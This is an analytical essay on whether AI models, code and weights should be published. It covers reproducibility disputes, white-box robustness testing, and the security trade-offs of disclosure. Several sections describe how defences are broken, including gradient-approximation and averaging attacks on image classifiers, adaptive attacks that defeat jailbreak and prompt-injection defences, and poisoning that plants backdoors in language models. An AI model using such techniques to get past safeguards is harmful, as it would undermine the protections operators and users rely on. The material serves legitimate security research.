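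Haibe-Kains, Adam and colleagues (2020), in *Transparency and reproducibility in artificial intelligence*, objected that nobody could reproduce the Google researchers' result from their description. The system combined three neural networks. The researchers had left out eight training settings and described a ninth unclearly. For two of the networks, they gave neither the length of training nor the learning rate, which sets how much each training step changes the weights.

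Google's researchers had explained that the code depended too heavily on internal tools and hardware to release. Haibe-Kains and colleagues answered that Google could still have published the code for people to read, with small artificial examples showing how to prepare the data. If the company could not share patients' images, it could have released the model's prediction and the correct answer for each case, so others could redo the statistics. They also asked for the trained model and suggested protecting patients with differential privacy, a training method that limits how much any one person's record can affect the weights.

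In their reply, Google's researchers supplied the missing settings but withheld the code and the model. They wrote that most of the system used software Google had already published, and that the rest mainly moved data around Google's own computers and had little scientific value. They did not own the American images, but any researcher could apply for access to the British ones. They said they withheld the model because regulators commonly treat such software as a medical device, the law on liability for its mistakes was unsettled, medical technology has to pay for its own development, and attackers might extract information about patients from the weights.

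These reasons support withholding the model more than withholding the code, which contains no patient records and cannot diagnose anyone. Outsiders also cannot judge whether code is unimportant until they see it. When Frank and Holz rebuilt the much simpler synthetic-image detector, they implemented one processing step differently because of its name.

The privacy concern is harder to dismiss. *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (2026) reports that defences against reconstructing training data have looked safer than they are, because researchers tested them only with fixed attacks. Attacks with simple changes to suit the defence recovered substantially more of the data. A hospital or company should therefore not publish weights trained on patient data merely because a standard attack failed to extract anything.

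Google later tested an updated version of the system with British hospitals and universities. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (Kelly, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) reports the results on mammograms of 115,973 women from five screening services. The system detected 54.1% of the cancers that doctors found within 39 months, compared with 43.7% for the first human reader. It cleared 94.3% of the women without cancer, compared with 95.2% for the reader.

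The researchers then ran the system alongside normal screening at 12 sites, without letting it affect anyone's care. At the two services that ran these sites, it initially flagged 11.3% and 12.3% of women for further tests, while the first human readers recalled 3.8% and 5.3%. The researchers had set its threshold on older images, mostly from 2016, and both the equipment and the readers' habits had changed by 2023. After about two weeks they adjusted the threshold, and the system's rates fell to 6.7% and 10%.

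Finding this problem did not require publishing the weights, because the system ran in a secure cloud and the hospitals supplied new images. A lack of data limited the search for bias. Kelly and colleagues saw no systematic disadvantage for any group, but only 21 women of mixed ethnicity in the study had cancer, too few for a reliable comparison. They estimate that a proper test needs 10,000 to 15,000 examinations per group. However, Google employees were among the researchers, so the study is not an independent replication. With a published model, other hospitals could have run the same checks without Google's participation.

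Google was not unusual in withholding its materials. *Exploring Artificial Intelligence Biases in Predictive Models for Cancer Diagnosis* found that only two of the nine studies it examined shared both their data and materials such as code and training settings.

### A paper with query access: AlphaFold 3

A similar dispute arose in 2024 over AlphaFold 3, a model that outsiders could at least query. Abramson et al. (2024) described it in *Nature* on 8 May. AlphaFold 3, from Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, predicts the shapes of proteins and of the molecules that bind to them. DeepMind let people use it on a website for non-commercial purposes but published neither the code nor the weights. The website accepted only certain binding molecules and chemical modifications, so researchers could not test the model on others.

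Wankowicz, Beltrao and colleagues protested to the journal's editors in an open letter, *AlphaFold3 Transparency and Reproducibility*. They pointed out that other scientists had built new methods on AlphaFold 2's open code, and complained that the journal's own reviewers had not received AlphaFold 3's code despite asking repeatedly. The letter had over 1,000 signatures by the end of May, according to GEN's *AlphaFold 3 angst limited accessibility stirs outcry from researchers*.

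*Nature* defended its decision in a statement to Retraction Watch (*Nature earns ire over lack of code availability*, 2024). The journal said it considers many factors, including biosecurity, when deciding whether to require code. It also pointed to the paper's pseudocode, which describes the algorithms step by step but isn't code a computer can run. But according to the letter, turning the pseudocode into working software would take months. The biologist Mohammed AlQuraishi and his group began doing so anyway, partly so that people could train new versions on private data.

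DeepMind said that the website balanced access for research against its business interests, since its sister company Isomorphic Labs uses AlphaFold 3 to develop drugs. *Why AlphaFold3 needs to be open source*, an essay from the biochemists' society ASBMB, argues that journals should hold large companies to the same standards as everyone else. DeepMind could have announced its results in a preprint or a blog post and waited to publish in a journal until it was ready to release the materials.

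DeepMind soon promised a fuller release within six months, and published AlphaFold3's code for non-commercial use on 11 November 2024. A *Nature* report reprinted in Human Progress' *AI protein prediction tool AlphaFold3 is now more open* adds that academic scientists could request the weights. Approval took two to three days, according to Tom (2024), who announced the release on a university mailing list.

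The release answered much of the scientific objection, because academics could now run the model and compare the code with the paper. It did little for company scientists, and it came six months after the results that people wanted to check. DeepMind may have needed that time to prepare the code for the public, but the reviewers could have read it without that preparation.

### Why robustness claims need white-box testing

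A failed attack is only weak evidence that a model is robust, because a better attack might have succeeded. Testers usually need the weights to build the best attacks on an image classifier.

In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) showed how easily researchers mistake a weak attack for a strong defence. They studied nine supposedly effective defences against attackers with full access, all accepted that year by a leading machine-learning conference. Seven worked by obstructing the gradient, which kept the usual attacks from finding the pictures that would fool the model, although those pictures still existed. Their new attacks broke six of the seven completely and one partly.

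Some of these defences first cleaned up the picture with a step g that has no usable gradient, then passed the result to an ordinary classifier f. The cleaning step is supposed to change the picture very little, so g(x) ≈ x. An attacker can therefore run the picture through g as usual, but leave g out when calculating the gradient:

∇f(g(x)) ≈ ∇f(z), with z = g(x).

Other defences altered each picture at random, so the gradient pointed in a different direction each time. Athalye and colleagues averaged the gradient over many random alterations to find a direction that worked for most of them. Both techniques require the classifier's gradient, and therefore its weights.

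The six defences that failed completely had an accuracy of 0% to 9% under attack. The two that did not obstruct the gradient both used adversarial training, and one of them still had 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10. Athalye and colleagues explain that developers often overrate their own defences because they have to show that no attack can work, while an attacker has to find only one that does.

Some results suggest that a test is faulty. An attack that may change a picture without limit should always succeed, because it can replace the picture entirely. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025), a study of classifiers that read voters' marks, reports a model that still had 16% accuracy under such an attack. The attack was at fault, so its results at smaller limits were unreliable too. A test is also suspect if an attack works better without the model's weights than with them, but testers can notice this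 only if they have the weights.

Researchers still make these mistakes. A 2024 defence called "ensemble everything everywhere" adds noise to copies of an image at several resolutions and combines the predictions of different layers of the network. In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) trained the defence using its inventors' public code and attacked it with changes of up to 8/255. The table shows its accuracy on 100 images from each dataset as they improved the attack.

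| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| Standard attack used by the inventors | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| Gradient attack with 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| Same attack, built on a version with a simpler rule for combining verdicts | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| Gradient also averaged over the random noise | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| More steps, more averaging and a different loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |

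None of these techniques was new, but they required a model that the testers could take apart. On CIFAR-10, the largest gain came from replacing one component, attacking the simplified model and then testing the altered images on the full model. Someone who could only query the defence could not have done this.

The testers also checked the inventors' original attack. They retrained the model's last layer so that every input was certain to have a picture near it that would fool the model, then ran the attack. It found such a picture only 60% of the time, so its failures against the real defence were weak evidence of robustness.

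The public code did not let the testers examine the larger models. The inventors had reported slightly higher robustness for these models, but had not released them or their training code. Outsiders need the weights to test a particular model, even when the code alone is enough to test the method.

Testers make mistakes as well. In the first version of their report, a bug allowed changes to pictures up to ten times larger than the limit. Stanislav Fort, one of the defence's inventors, found the bug. The testers corrected the figures and now recommend saving the altered pictures and checking them with a separate program.

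### Language models and software agents

Developers of language models have often tested their defences less thoroughly than Athalye and colleagues recommended in 2018. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) examined 12 defences against jailbreaks and against prompt injections, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the model reads, such as an email. Most of the defences' developers had reported that attacks almost never succeeded. Attacks that Nasr and colleagues adapted to each defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12. Against two defences that only rearranged or marked the text given to the model, the success rate rose from as low as 1% to over 95%.

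The weights were less important for these attacks on text than they are for attacks on images. Nasr and colleagues consider gradient attacks on text still unreliable, because small changes in wording can have large and unpredictable effects. They recommend methods that work on the text directly, such as automated search and human testers. More than 500 people entered their online contest, and together they succeeded in every scenario. For jailbreaks, testers who know how a defence works and can make many queries may therefore learn nearly as much as testers with the weights. Such testing needs the provider's cooperation, because ordinary customers face query limits and may lose their accounts.

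Gradient attacks still work well on agents that look at pictures. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) tested agents on pictures of online shop pages that an attacker had altered. With compressed pictures, accuracy was 40.0% when the attacker did not know about the compression and 8.3% when the attacker did. With added noise, the corresponding figures were 39.6% and 12.1%. The informed attacker used both of the 2018 techniques, ignoring the compression step when calculating the gradient and averaging over the noise.

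Developers can run informed tests without publishing anything. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) describes Google attacking its own models in this way. But outsiders then have to trust the company's account of how hard its testers tried.

Testing by people who know the method is especially important for protections that nobody can update. *Adversarial Attacks for Good* (2026) surveys tools that alter pictures before their owners post them, to protect them from unwanted processing by AI. Owners cannot improve the protection after posting, and claims about these tools most often fail when an attacker knows the method.

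### Hosted models that change

Query access is enough to find many failures. *Old Tricks, New Models* (2026), for example, tests whether commercial image-moderation services remain stable under simple changes to a picture that are not computed to attack any particular service.

Attack results on hosted models are hard to replicate, because companies change the models without announcing it. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*, note that some of these changes are repairs made in response to new attacks. Suppose one team fools a service 60% of the time in March, and another team, using a different method, fools it only 10% of the time in June. The second method may be worse, or the company may have repaired the model in between. Neither team can return to the March version to find out. If the service also has filters around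 the model, the teams cannot tell whether the model or a filter stopped an attack.

Even a simple accuracy result may no longer apply if the model changes. *Can Open Be Too Open?* (Zingg, Tramèr and colleagues, 2026) points out that a company can serve customers a different model from the one outsiders measured. People who download the weights can test and use the same file.

A company could keep dated versions of a model available so that researchers can repeat one another's experiments. If an old version has a serious flaw, keeping it available conflicts with the company's duty to protect its users. In that case, the company could withdraw the version from customers but keep it available to researchers.

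### What security research gains from public models

Security researchers often train their own models to attack, which can give misleading results. In *SecurityNet*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024) collected 910 public image classifiers trained on 42 datasets so that others could test their methods on models built for ordinary purposes. On CIFAR-100, the models in well-known attack papers averaged 69.0% accuracy, compared with 78.5% for the public models built for high performance.

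Some earlier findings did not hold for the public models. Previous work had suggested that an attacker could copy a model better by training a larger network to imitate it, but using a larger network did not help. Copying was also ineffective against a classifier with 145 million weights, which was far more complex than the usual targets.

The researchers also tried Neural Cleanse, a tool that looks for backdoors, hidden triggers that make a model misbehave. It flagged 20.9% of the high-performance models trained on CIFAR-10 and 13.7% of those trained on pictures of house numbers. The researchers had assumed these models contained no backdoors, and they confirmed that the alarms were false by inspecting the supposed triggers by hand. A company that screened similar models with this tool would reject about one in five harmless CIFAR-10 models.

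Research on open-weight models can also benefit closed ones. Zingg and colleagues note that researchers learned much of what they know about language models' weaknesses by studying open-weight models, then applied those findings to closed ones.

### What full publication still leaves unverified

Zingg and colleagues doubt that publishing a language model's weights, data and training code makes it as trustworthy as open-source software. A programmer can rebuild a program from its source code and check that the result matches the published file bit for bit, but retraining a large language model does not produce the same weights, even with the same code and data.

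Retraining a model on the same data can produce different weights, and one cause is rounding. On a machine that keeps three digits, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. But adding 0.4 + 0.4 first gives 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101. Chips that work in parallel may add numbers in a different order each time, and the small differences can grow over a long training run. Very few organisations could also afford to retrain the largest models. Outsiders therefore have no practical way to confirm that the published weights came from the published data.

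Secure hardware might help by running the training and signing a record of the code, data and resulting weights. Users would then have to trust the hardware manufacturer instead of the developer. So far, researchers have shown this to be practical only for small models and for further training of existing ones. Another approach makes training repeatable enough to verify. It has worked for models with about a billion weights, but checking the result takes a lot of computing power.

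These problems are less serious for small models. Frank and Holz confirmed the main findings about the synthetic-image detector without reproducing its exact weights, because similar accuracy was enough. Similar accuracy would not have shown that the published file contained no backdoor.

Weights are also much harder to inspect than source code, which a reviewer can follow line by line. Nobody can reliably predict a language model's behaviour by reading its weights, and the training data is too large to examine thoroughly. Zingg and colleagues cite evidence that a few poisoned documents can plant a backdoor, and a theoretical result that some backdoors are undetectable even to someone with the weights. Publication does allow outsiders to make narrower checks: they can search the training data for benchmark questions that would inflate the model's score, and examine the code that loads the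 model for malicious instructions.

Developers cannot always fix a flaw once it is found. Programmers can often repair software by changing a few lines, and users have a reason to install the repair. But light retraining of a language model may only hide the problem, and training it again from scratch is expensive. People who want to misuse the model will also keep the old version. Zingg and colleagues therefore conclude that, for jailbreaks and prompt injections, openness about language models currently helps attackers more than defenders.

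Their argument does not make publication less useful for robustness testing. Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues could measure how the image defence behaved under attack without being able to interpret its weights. But a developer should not claim that users can trust a model simply because everything about it is public.

### How far researcher-only access could replace publication

When a developer cannot share data, Haibe-Kains and colleagues accepted the compromise of letting some highly trained, independent investigators see it and verify the analysis. A developer could do the same with weights. Researchers with a fixed copy of the model, its filters and its code could run all the tests described here, including white-box attacks.

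Such access is convincing only if testers are free to publish unfavourable results and other researchers can get the same version and repeat the work. Zingg and colleagues mention audits under confidentiality agreements as an option for closed models, but expect these models to receive less scrutiny. A developer who chooses the testers can also avoid those most likely to find faults. The ensemble defence shows the value of testing by several independent groups. Two teams evaluated it at about the same time, and one of its inventors corrected an error that the first report had missed.

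Restricted access is a poorer substitute for publication when researchers want to compare many models or build on existing ones. If the models in *SecurityNet* had been restricted, its developers would have needed each owner's permission to collect them and could not have passed them on to others. The scientists who extended AlphaFold 2 likewise needed code they could change and share.

Giving independent researchers access to a detector or diagnostic system could provide most of the verification that publishing it would. The developer should normally also publish the training code, so that people without approved access can at least test the method. For detectors, this carries a risk, because forgers could use the code to train a good surrogate. The risk is smaller for a system like Google's breast-screening model, because few people have a motive to fool it and the code would reveal nothing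 about patients.

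## When disclosure helps defenders more than attackers

Security engineers faced this trade-off long before machine learning, because publishing source code helps both the people who repair a program and those who break into it. Many start from Kerckhoffs' principle that only the key should have to stay secret, which Auguste Kerckhoffs set out in an 1883 article on military cryptography.

### What would count as a classifier's key

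This principle is workable because the owner of a good key can change it in moments, and the old key reveals nothing about the new one. A nearly correct key is also useless, so someone who has 60% of the bits of a modern key right, without knowing which ones, still cannot read the message.

Nothing in an ordinary classifier meets this standard. The weights, the most obvious candidate, fail because attackers in the linear example could still use a surrogate that agreed with the target on only 60% of the pixels. Random noise added to each picture is as easy to change as a key, but attackers can average over it. Ding and colleagues' separately trained versions come closer to meeting the standard, but they protect less with each leak, so the owner soon runs out of effective replacements.

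Kerckhoffs' principle is a sound reason for developers to test models as if attackers have the weights, but it does not imply that developers should release the weights. An army can lose a cipher machine and still keep its messages secret if the key is safe, whereas a fragile classifier has no secret key to protect it once the weights are out.

### The argument that openness makes no difference

The security engineer Ross Anderson, in *Security in Open versus Closed Systems* (2002), argued that under standard assumptions, opening a system to inspection helps attackers and defenders equally. He was writing about software, and his model starts with a program that contains many bugs. A random test triggers bug i with a small probability rᵢ, and the developer removes each bug the first time it causes a failure. After t tests, bug i is still there with probability of about e^(−rᵢt). The chance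 that the next test fails is therefore

F(t) = Σ rᵢ e^(−rᵢt), summed over all the bugs.

This chance falls as testing goes on, so the first t tests must have found at least t × F(t) bugs. They cannot have found more than the N bugs that were there at the start, which means that F(t) is at most N/t. Anderson argues that in a large program the failure rate in fact stays close to

F(t) ≈ K/t

over a wide range of t, where K depends on the initial quality of the code. This happens, for example, if the number of bugs with a rate near r is proportional to 1/r. The sum then becomes the integral of r × (K/r) × e^(−rt) over all rates r, which is K/t. The result fits a rule of thumb among safety engineers, that a program needs at least 10,000 hours of testing before it will run for 10,000 hours between failures.

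Now suppose that the developer hides the source code from everyone who tests or attacks the program, and that this makes each bug λ times harder to find. Every rᵢ becomes rᵢ/λ, and the failure rate is

Σ (rᵢ/λ) e^(−rᵢt/λ) ≈ (1/λ) × K/(t/λ) = K/t.

The λ cancels because, although attackers need longer to find any particular bug, the testers were also slower and left more bugs to find.

The factor λ does not cancel if the testers had the source code and the attackers do not. The failure rate is K/(λt), so secrecy helps the defender. A company that tests a model with full access and then offers it only as a service starts with this advantage. Anderson expected software companies to lose it quickly, because outsiders without the source soon do most of the testing. If the source makes a tester 100 times as effective, 50 employees test as effectively as 5,000 outsiders, but a popular product may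 have tens of thousands of outside testers.

### Flaws that nobody can fix

Anderson never claimed that real systems behave this way. In a later version, *Open and Closed Systems are Equivalent (that is, in an ideal world)*, he lists the argument's assumptions: there are enough bugs for statistical methods to apply, the bugs are independent and identically distributed, testers find them at random, and developers fix them as soon as they are found. He presents the theorem as a way to see which departures from these conditions matter.

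Trained models have many flaws. Carlini and Farid could alter nearly every fake picture they tried so that a detector accepted it as real. But these flaws are related, since a single adversarial patch fooled the detector on thousands of pictures. Anderson notes that related bugs can favour either side. Programmers developed general tools against stack overflows, a common family of bugs, and this may have favoured defenders. Attackers benefited more in the case of the processors that protect bank customers' PINs. Few outsiders paid attention to these processors for about 20 years, but after researchers published the first attacks in late 2000, others found many more, and the technology became largely ineffective. Synthetic-image detectors have so far been more like the bank processors.

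Attackers who have a model's gradient also don't search at random. Anderson's model can account for this with a larger λ if attackers and defenders gain equally from the weights, but λ may then be far above the estimate of 3 to 5 he cites for mature software. In the linear example, knowing the weights made an attack 100 times as effective as a random change.

The case for disclosure depends most on the assumption that developers fix the flaws they find. Even software companies are slow to do this. Anderson mentions a study in which IBM fixed mainframe bugs the eighth time customers reported them. Adversarial examples usually have no lasting fix, as the repeated failure of published defences has shown.

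A small addition to the model shows why this is so important. Suppose that some flaws cannot be fixed, and that together they let a random attempt succeed with probability U if the attacker has the weights and U/λ if not. The fixable flaws cancel as before, which leaves

published weights: K/t + U

secret weights: K/t + U/λ.

Further testing reduces K/t but not U. If K/t is 0.0001, U is 0.01 and λ is 100, an attempt succeeds with probability 0.0101 against the published model and 0.0002 against the secret one, a fiftyfold difference. These numbers are invented, but regardless of the exact values, secrecy helps more when a model has more weaknesses that its developer cannot repair.

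Releasing a model's weights helps attackers less when they already have a good surrogate, a similar model they can use to develop attacks. In Neekhara and colleagues' tests on deepfake detectors, attacks succeeded every time when developed with the target's weights and 61% of the time on average when developed with another detector's. The ratio of these success rates, λ, is only about 1.6.

Some faults in models are ordinary ones that a developer can repair. The breast-screening researchers corrected a badly set threshold after two weeks, and the compression pattern that Carlini and Farid noticed in a detector's weights may indicate a fault in its training data. Anderson's symmetry is a better guide for faults like these, and publication also helps because many people look for them.

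Even where fixes exist, a very large number of rare flaws favours the attacker. Anderson imagines a program with a million bugs, each of which takes a billion hours to find on average. An attacker needs only about 1,000 hours to find one. A defender who tests for a million hours will remove about 1,000 bugs, or 0.1%, and will almost certainly miss the one the attacker found. The security researcher Eric Rescorla concluded from this, Anderson reports, that disclosing and fixing such bugs may do net harm, because the repaired program is hardly any safer and every copy that users have not yet updated becomes trivial to attack. Downloaded models are an extreme case, since their developer cannot update the copies.

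### Who gains from disclosure

In *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security* (2004), the legal scholar Peter Swire asks separately how much a disclosure tells attackers that they did not know and how much it improves the defence. The answers give four cases. The examples in the last column apply these cases to trained models and do not come from Swire.

| Case | Help to attackers | Help to defenders | Possible example |
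|---|---|---|---|
| Open source | Small | Large | Training code for a breast-screening model |
| Military | Large | Small | Weights of a fragile detector that one company runs and tests itself |
| Information sharing | Large | Large | Weights of a detector that many newsrooms need |
| Public domain | Small | Small | One more general-purpose image encoder |

Swire's information-sharing case resembles the exchange of intelligence between agencies such as the FBI and the CIA. The defenders need the information, but its owner has good reason to control who receives it.

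Swire also explains why soldiers trust secrecy more than programmers do. A hidden trap works best against the first attack. It soon stops surprising attackers who can easily return and learn each time, as they can with a firewall or a program sold to millions. *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security* (Swire, 2001), an earlier draft, adds communication among attackers as a factor. A detector that screens uploads to a social network faces repeated attacks, and a forger who finds a reusable patch can share it. A detector that an investigator runs once, on a picture whose maker will never learn the result, is much closer to the military case.

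Swire concludes that disclosure helps defenders most when there are many of them, the owner cannot reach them without also reaching attackers, and nobody can order them to adopt a defence. Companies that build products on a public image encoder fit this description. The encoder's publisher doesn't know who they all are, so a warning about a weakness has to be public. A social network with its own detector is in the opposite position, because it can brief its engineers privately and replace the model itself.

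Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, focus more on what happens after disclosure. They ask whether each side would have obtained the knowledge anyway and whether it has the skill to use it. For defenders, they also ask how many people will look for a solution, whether one exists, and how easily it can spread.

Software usually does well on the last two questions. A programmer can often write a fix within weeks, and millions of computers then install it automatically. Shevlane and Dafoe contrast this with a weakness in master-key systems, which a computer-security researcher published in 2003. Anyone with an ordinary key to one door in a building could work out the key that opens all of them. The researcher knew of no simple and completely effective fix except giving up master keys, which meant changing locks building by building. People's habit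 of recognising one another by voice is even harder to replace, and criminals have exploited it by imitating a chief executive over the telephone.

The answers to these two questions depend on the kind of model a developer publishes. The operator of a hosted detector may not have a repair, though installing one would be easy. The publisher of an open-weight language model cannot make users install a repair, even though it may have one. In both cases, disclosure helps much less than programmers expect.

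Shevlane and Dafoe also give one reason not to make a detector freely available. The developers of Grover, a model that writes fake news articles, found that when they discarded every article their detector caught, the remaining articles were harder to detect unless they retrained the detector on many of them.

They also expect publication to help moderately capable attackers most, because the most capable would discover the method themselves and the least capable could not use it. A paper's ideas mainly help skilled groups, its code helps less skilled ones, and trained weights help people who cannot afford the training. Wang and colleagues' synthetic-image detector is cheap to train, so its weights save an attacker little money. The weights are still valuable to someone attacking that particular detector, because nobody can reproduce them exactly on their own.

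Publishing a defensive idea helps defenders more if they would not have discovered it themselves. Large technology companies employ many machine-learning researchers and may well discover the idea before anyone publishes it. A newsroom probably would not, so it has more to gain from publication.

Developers often argue that releasing their model adds little because others will soon publish something similar. Shevlane and Dafoe exclude this argument from their framework, although it follows the usual way of measuring a release's effect. They ask instead what decision the developer would want the whole field to adopt, because otherwise every developer could excuse its release by pointing to the next one. Their objection is strong when developers can still coordinate, but much weaker when an equivalent model is already on thousands of computers.

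Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publication will reduce security in a significant share of cases where AI research could be misused, and more often than it does for software flaws. They do not measure these effects, and they leave out the other benefits of publishing research. Even for software, the evidence for openness is weaker than programmers sometimes suggest. *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* compared fully disclosed software flaws with flaws whose disclosure was limited. Full disclosure made attacks spread faster and reach more targets, and it raised the risk of a first attack.

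### What it costs to reveal a defence

A developer can disclose much less than the weights. Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum (2026), in *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*, measured how much security a developer loses by revealing only whether an image classifier has a defence against adversarial examples. Companies might want to disclose this to reassure customers.

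The researchers tested nine transfer attacks on 181 models trained on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet. They used 18 of the models as surrogates and the rest as targets. Some models were ordinary, and others were robust ones from RobustBench. The attacks could change each pixel by at most 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 4/255 on ImageNet.

Attacks generally worked better when the surrogate and the target were the same kind of model. On ImageNet, ordinary targets misclassified an average of 57.4% of the altered pictures when the surrogate was also ordinary, but 32.4% when the surrogate was robust. Robust targets misclassified an average of 30.0% with an ordinary surrogate and 32.6% with a robust one. An attacker therefore gains by knowing which kind of model the operator uses.

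Fenaux and colleagues treat this as a game in which the attacker and the operator each choose a kind of model. The table shows the percentage of ImageNet pictures that the target misclassifies under one attack, VNI-FGSM. The attacker wants a high percentage and the operator a low one.

| Attacker's surrogate | Operator uses an ordinary model | Operator uses a robust model |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 58.16 | 30.01 |
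| Robust | 34.84 | 36.41 |

If the operator always uses a robust model, the attacker will choose a robust surrogate and get 36.41%. The operator can do slightly better by using an ordinary model now and then. Let q be the share of the time that it does so. The attacker's expected result is

with an ordinary surrogate: 58.16q + 30.01(1 − q) = 30.01 + 28.15q

with a robust surrogate: 34.84q + 36.41(1 − q) = 36.41 − 1.57q.

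The attacker will pick whichever is higher, so the operator's best choice is the q that makes them equal. This gives 29.72q = 6.40, or q = 21.5%. Both surrogates then give the attacker 36.07%. By the same kind of calculation, the attacker's best mix is to use an ordinary surrogate 5.3% of the time.

Mixing no longer helps the operator if the attacker learns which model the operator has chosen before choosing a surrogate. The attacker gets 58.16% against an ordinary model and 36.41% against a robust one, so the operator chooses the robust model and does 0.34 percentage points worse than with the secret mix.

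The nine attacks and two datasets give 18 such games. Revealing the choice left the operator worse off in 11 of them, with losses of 0.02 to 1.04 points. When the attacker could also choose among the nine attacks, the loss was 0.18 points on ImageNet and zero on CIFAR-10.

### Publishing the odds but not the draw

The operator loses these points by revealing which model it has chosen, but it could announce the odds without losing any. Suppose it tells everyone that it draws a model at random for each picture and uses an ordinary one 21.5% of the time. An attacker who knows this figure, but not the result of the draw, still gets 36.07% with either surrogate. In any two-player game of this kind, where one side's gain is the other's loss, the best mix guarantees its result even against an opponent who knows the probabilities. Fenaux and colleagues did not find this because the operator must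 commit to one kind of model in their open version of the game.

The random draw is the nearest thing here to a key in Kerckhoffs' sense. It is easy to replace, and knowing one draw doesn't help an attacker predict the next. But it protects very little, since the operator gains only a third of a percentage point. An attacker might remove even that gain by building each picture on both kinds of surrogate at once, though the rules of the game do not allow this.

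The benefit of mixing in this example also comes entirely from ordinary accuracy. The ordinary models misclassify 24.22% of unaltered pictures and the robust ones 28.34%, and the table includes those errors. Subtracting them leaves only the errors that the attack added:

| Attacker's surrogate | Ordinary model | Robust model |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 33.94 | 1.67 |
| Robust | 10.62 | 8.07 |

The robust model is now better for the operator in both rows, so the operator has no reason to mix and loses nothing by announcing the choice. The original table is still a fair basis for the decision, because operators care about total errors. But the 0.34 points come more from sometimes using a more accurate model than from any protection secrecy provides. With AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, which produced the largest loss, mixing would still help after the same subtraction.

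In a shorter version of the study, Fenaux and colleagues conclude that a single, publicly announced defence is unlikely to give an operator the best protection. Their figures give at least slight support for using more than one defence. They give an operator little reason to hide that a model is robust, especially if customers or regulators want to know. The figures don't measure the harm from publishing the weights, because an attacker who had them would not need a surrogate.

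Publishing a robust model helps attackers against other people's robust models. Researchers had usually tested transfer attacks with ordinary surrogates only. When Fenaux and colleagues also let the attacker use robust ones, the best attack added 3.73 times as many errors to robust CIFAR-10 targets and 2.15 times as many on ImageNet. How robust the surrogate was did not seem to matter much. This weakens the earlier suggestion, based on only four deepfake detectors, that more robust models make better surrogates.

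### When secrecy harms honest users

In all of these arguments, only the attacker adapts to the classifier. Honest people sometimes adapt too, and secrecy can then make the classifier less accurate. Researchers study this as strategic classification, usually with the example of a bank that decides on loans. Applicants who know the bank's rule can make themselves look more creditworthy, for instance by holding several credit cards, without becoming more likely to repay.

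Suppose the bank wants to lend to everyone whose true score is at least 600, and applicants can add up to 20 points by such tricks before the effort outweighs the benefit. The bank can allow for this by setting the bar at 620. If it publishes the bar, everyone with a true score of 600 or more can reach it and nobody else can, so the bank makes no mistakes.

Now suppose the bank keeps the bar secret and applicants believe it is 615. Those with true scores between 600 and 615 raise themselves to 615 and stop, while those between 615 and 620 think they have already passed. The bank rejects all of them, so a misjudgement of 5 points excludes every qualified applicant between 600 and 620. The damage is smaller if applicants believe the bar is 625. Those between 600 and 605 give up because 625 is out of reach, but those between 605 and 625 make the effort and pass.

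Ghalme, Nair and colleagues (2021), in *Strategic Classification in the Dark*, call the resulting increase in the bank's error rate the price of opacity. Let f be the bank's rule and g the applicants' guess at it. Then

price of opacity = error rate when applicants respond to g − error rate when they respond to f.

They prove that everyone whose result changes under secrecy goes from approval to rejection. Each of these rejections is a new mistake if the person was qualified and corrects an old mistake if they were not. The bank cannot correct more mistakes than it was making with an open rule. So if the share of people whose result changes is more than twice the bank's error rate under the open rule, the new mistakes outnumber the corrections and secrecy makes the bank less accurate.

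The researchers tested this on 20,222 loan requests from Prosper, an American lending website. They simulated applicants who each saw a sample of past decisions, inferred the rule and changed their applications accordingly. Secrecy raised the error rate by about 9 percentage points when the samples were small, and still by about 4 points when each applicant saw 4,096 past decisions, far more than a real applicant is likely to see. When applicants were poorly informed, the secret rule rejected roughly half of the qualified applicants whom an open rule would have approved, so people with few contacts to learn from would suffer most.

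The experiment simulated the applicants' behaviour and treated Prosper's own risk grades, rather than records of who repaid, as the correct answers. Secrecy can also make a classifier more accurate, as it did in one artificial population no matter how many decisions people had seen.

The bank differs from a detector's operator in two ways. First, the bank's rule already allows for applicants who know it and can gain only a limited number of points. A detector trained in the ordinary way does not allow for forgers who have its weights, and they can push its score almost anywhere. Second, honest photographers do not normally adjust their pictures to pass a detector, so they gain little from seeing its weights.

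Keeping a classifier secret is harder to justify when honest people must satisfy it, as in loan or job screening, and its developer has made it robust to the tricks applicants can realistically use. Ghalme and colleagues show that a bank could also avoid the harm from secrecy if it knew exactly what applicants believed about its rule, but they consider this unrealistic. Telling each rejected applicant how far they fell short would help honest people without revealing the whole rule, but it would also give attackers the exact scores that make a secret model easiest to copy.

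## Who is given access to detectors and filters

Most people who need a detector depend on somebody else's. Journalists, fact-checkers and courts, for example, rarely build their own detectors of synthetic pictures. The company or laboratory that has one must decide how many outsiders to give access to, knowing that forgers will try to get it too.

### The detection dilemma

As a detector becomes easier to use, it also becomes easier to evade, a problem Leibowicz and colleagues call the detection dilemma. They developed their account with ten practitioners from international news organisations, large technology companies, machine-learning research, and human rights and misinformation work. The group held three one-hour workshops and had three weeks to comment on the first ideas. The account reflects the group's informed judgement at the end of 2020, and the work did not measure how quickly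 a detector loses accuracy as more people use it.

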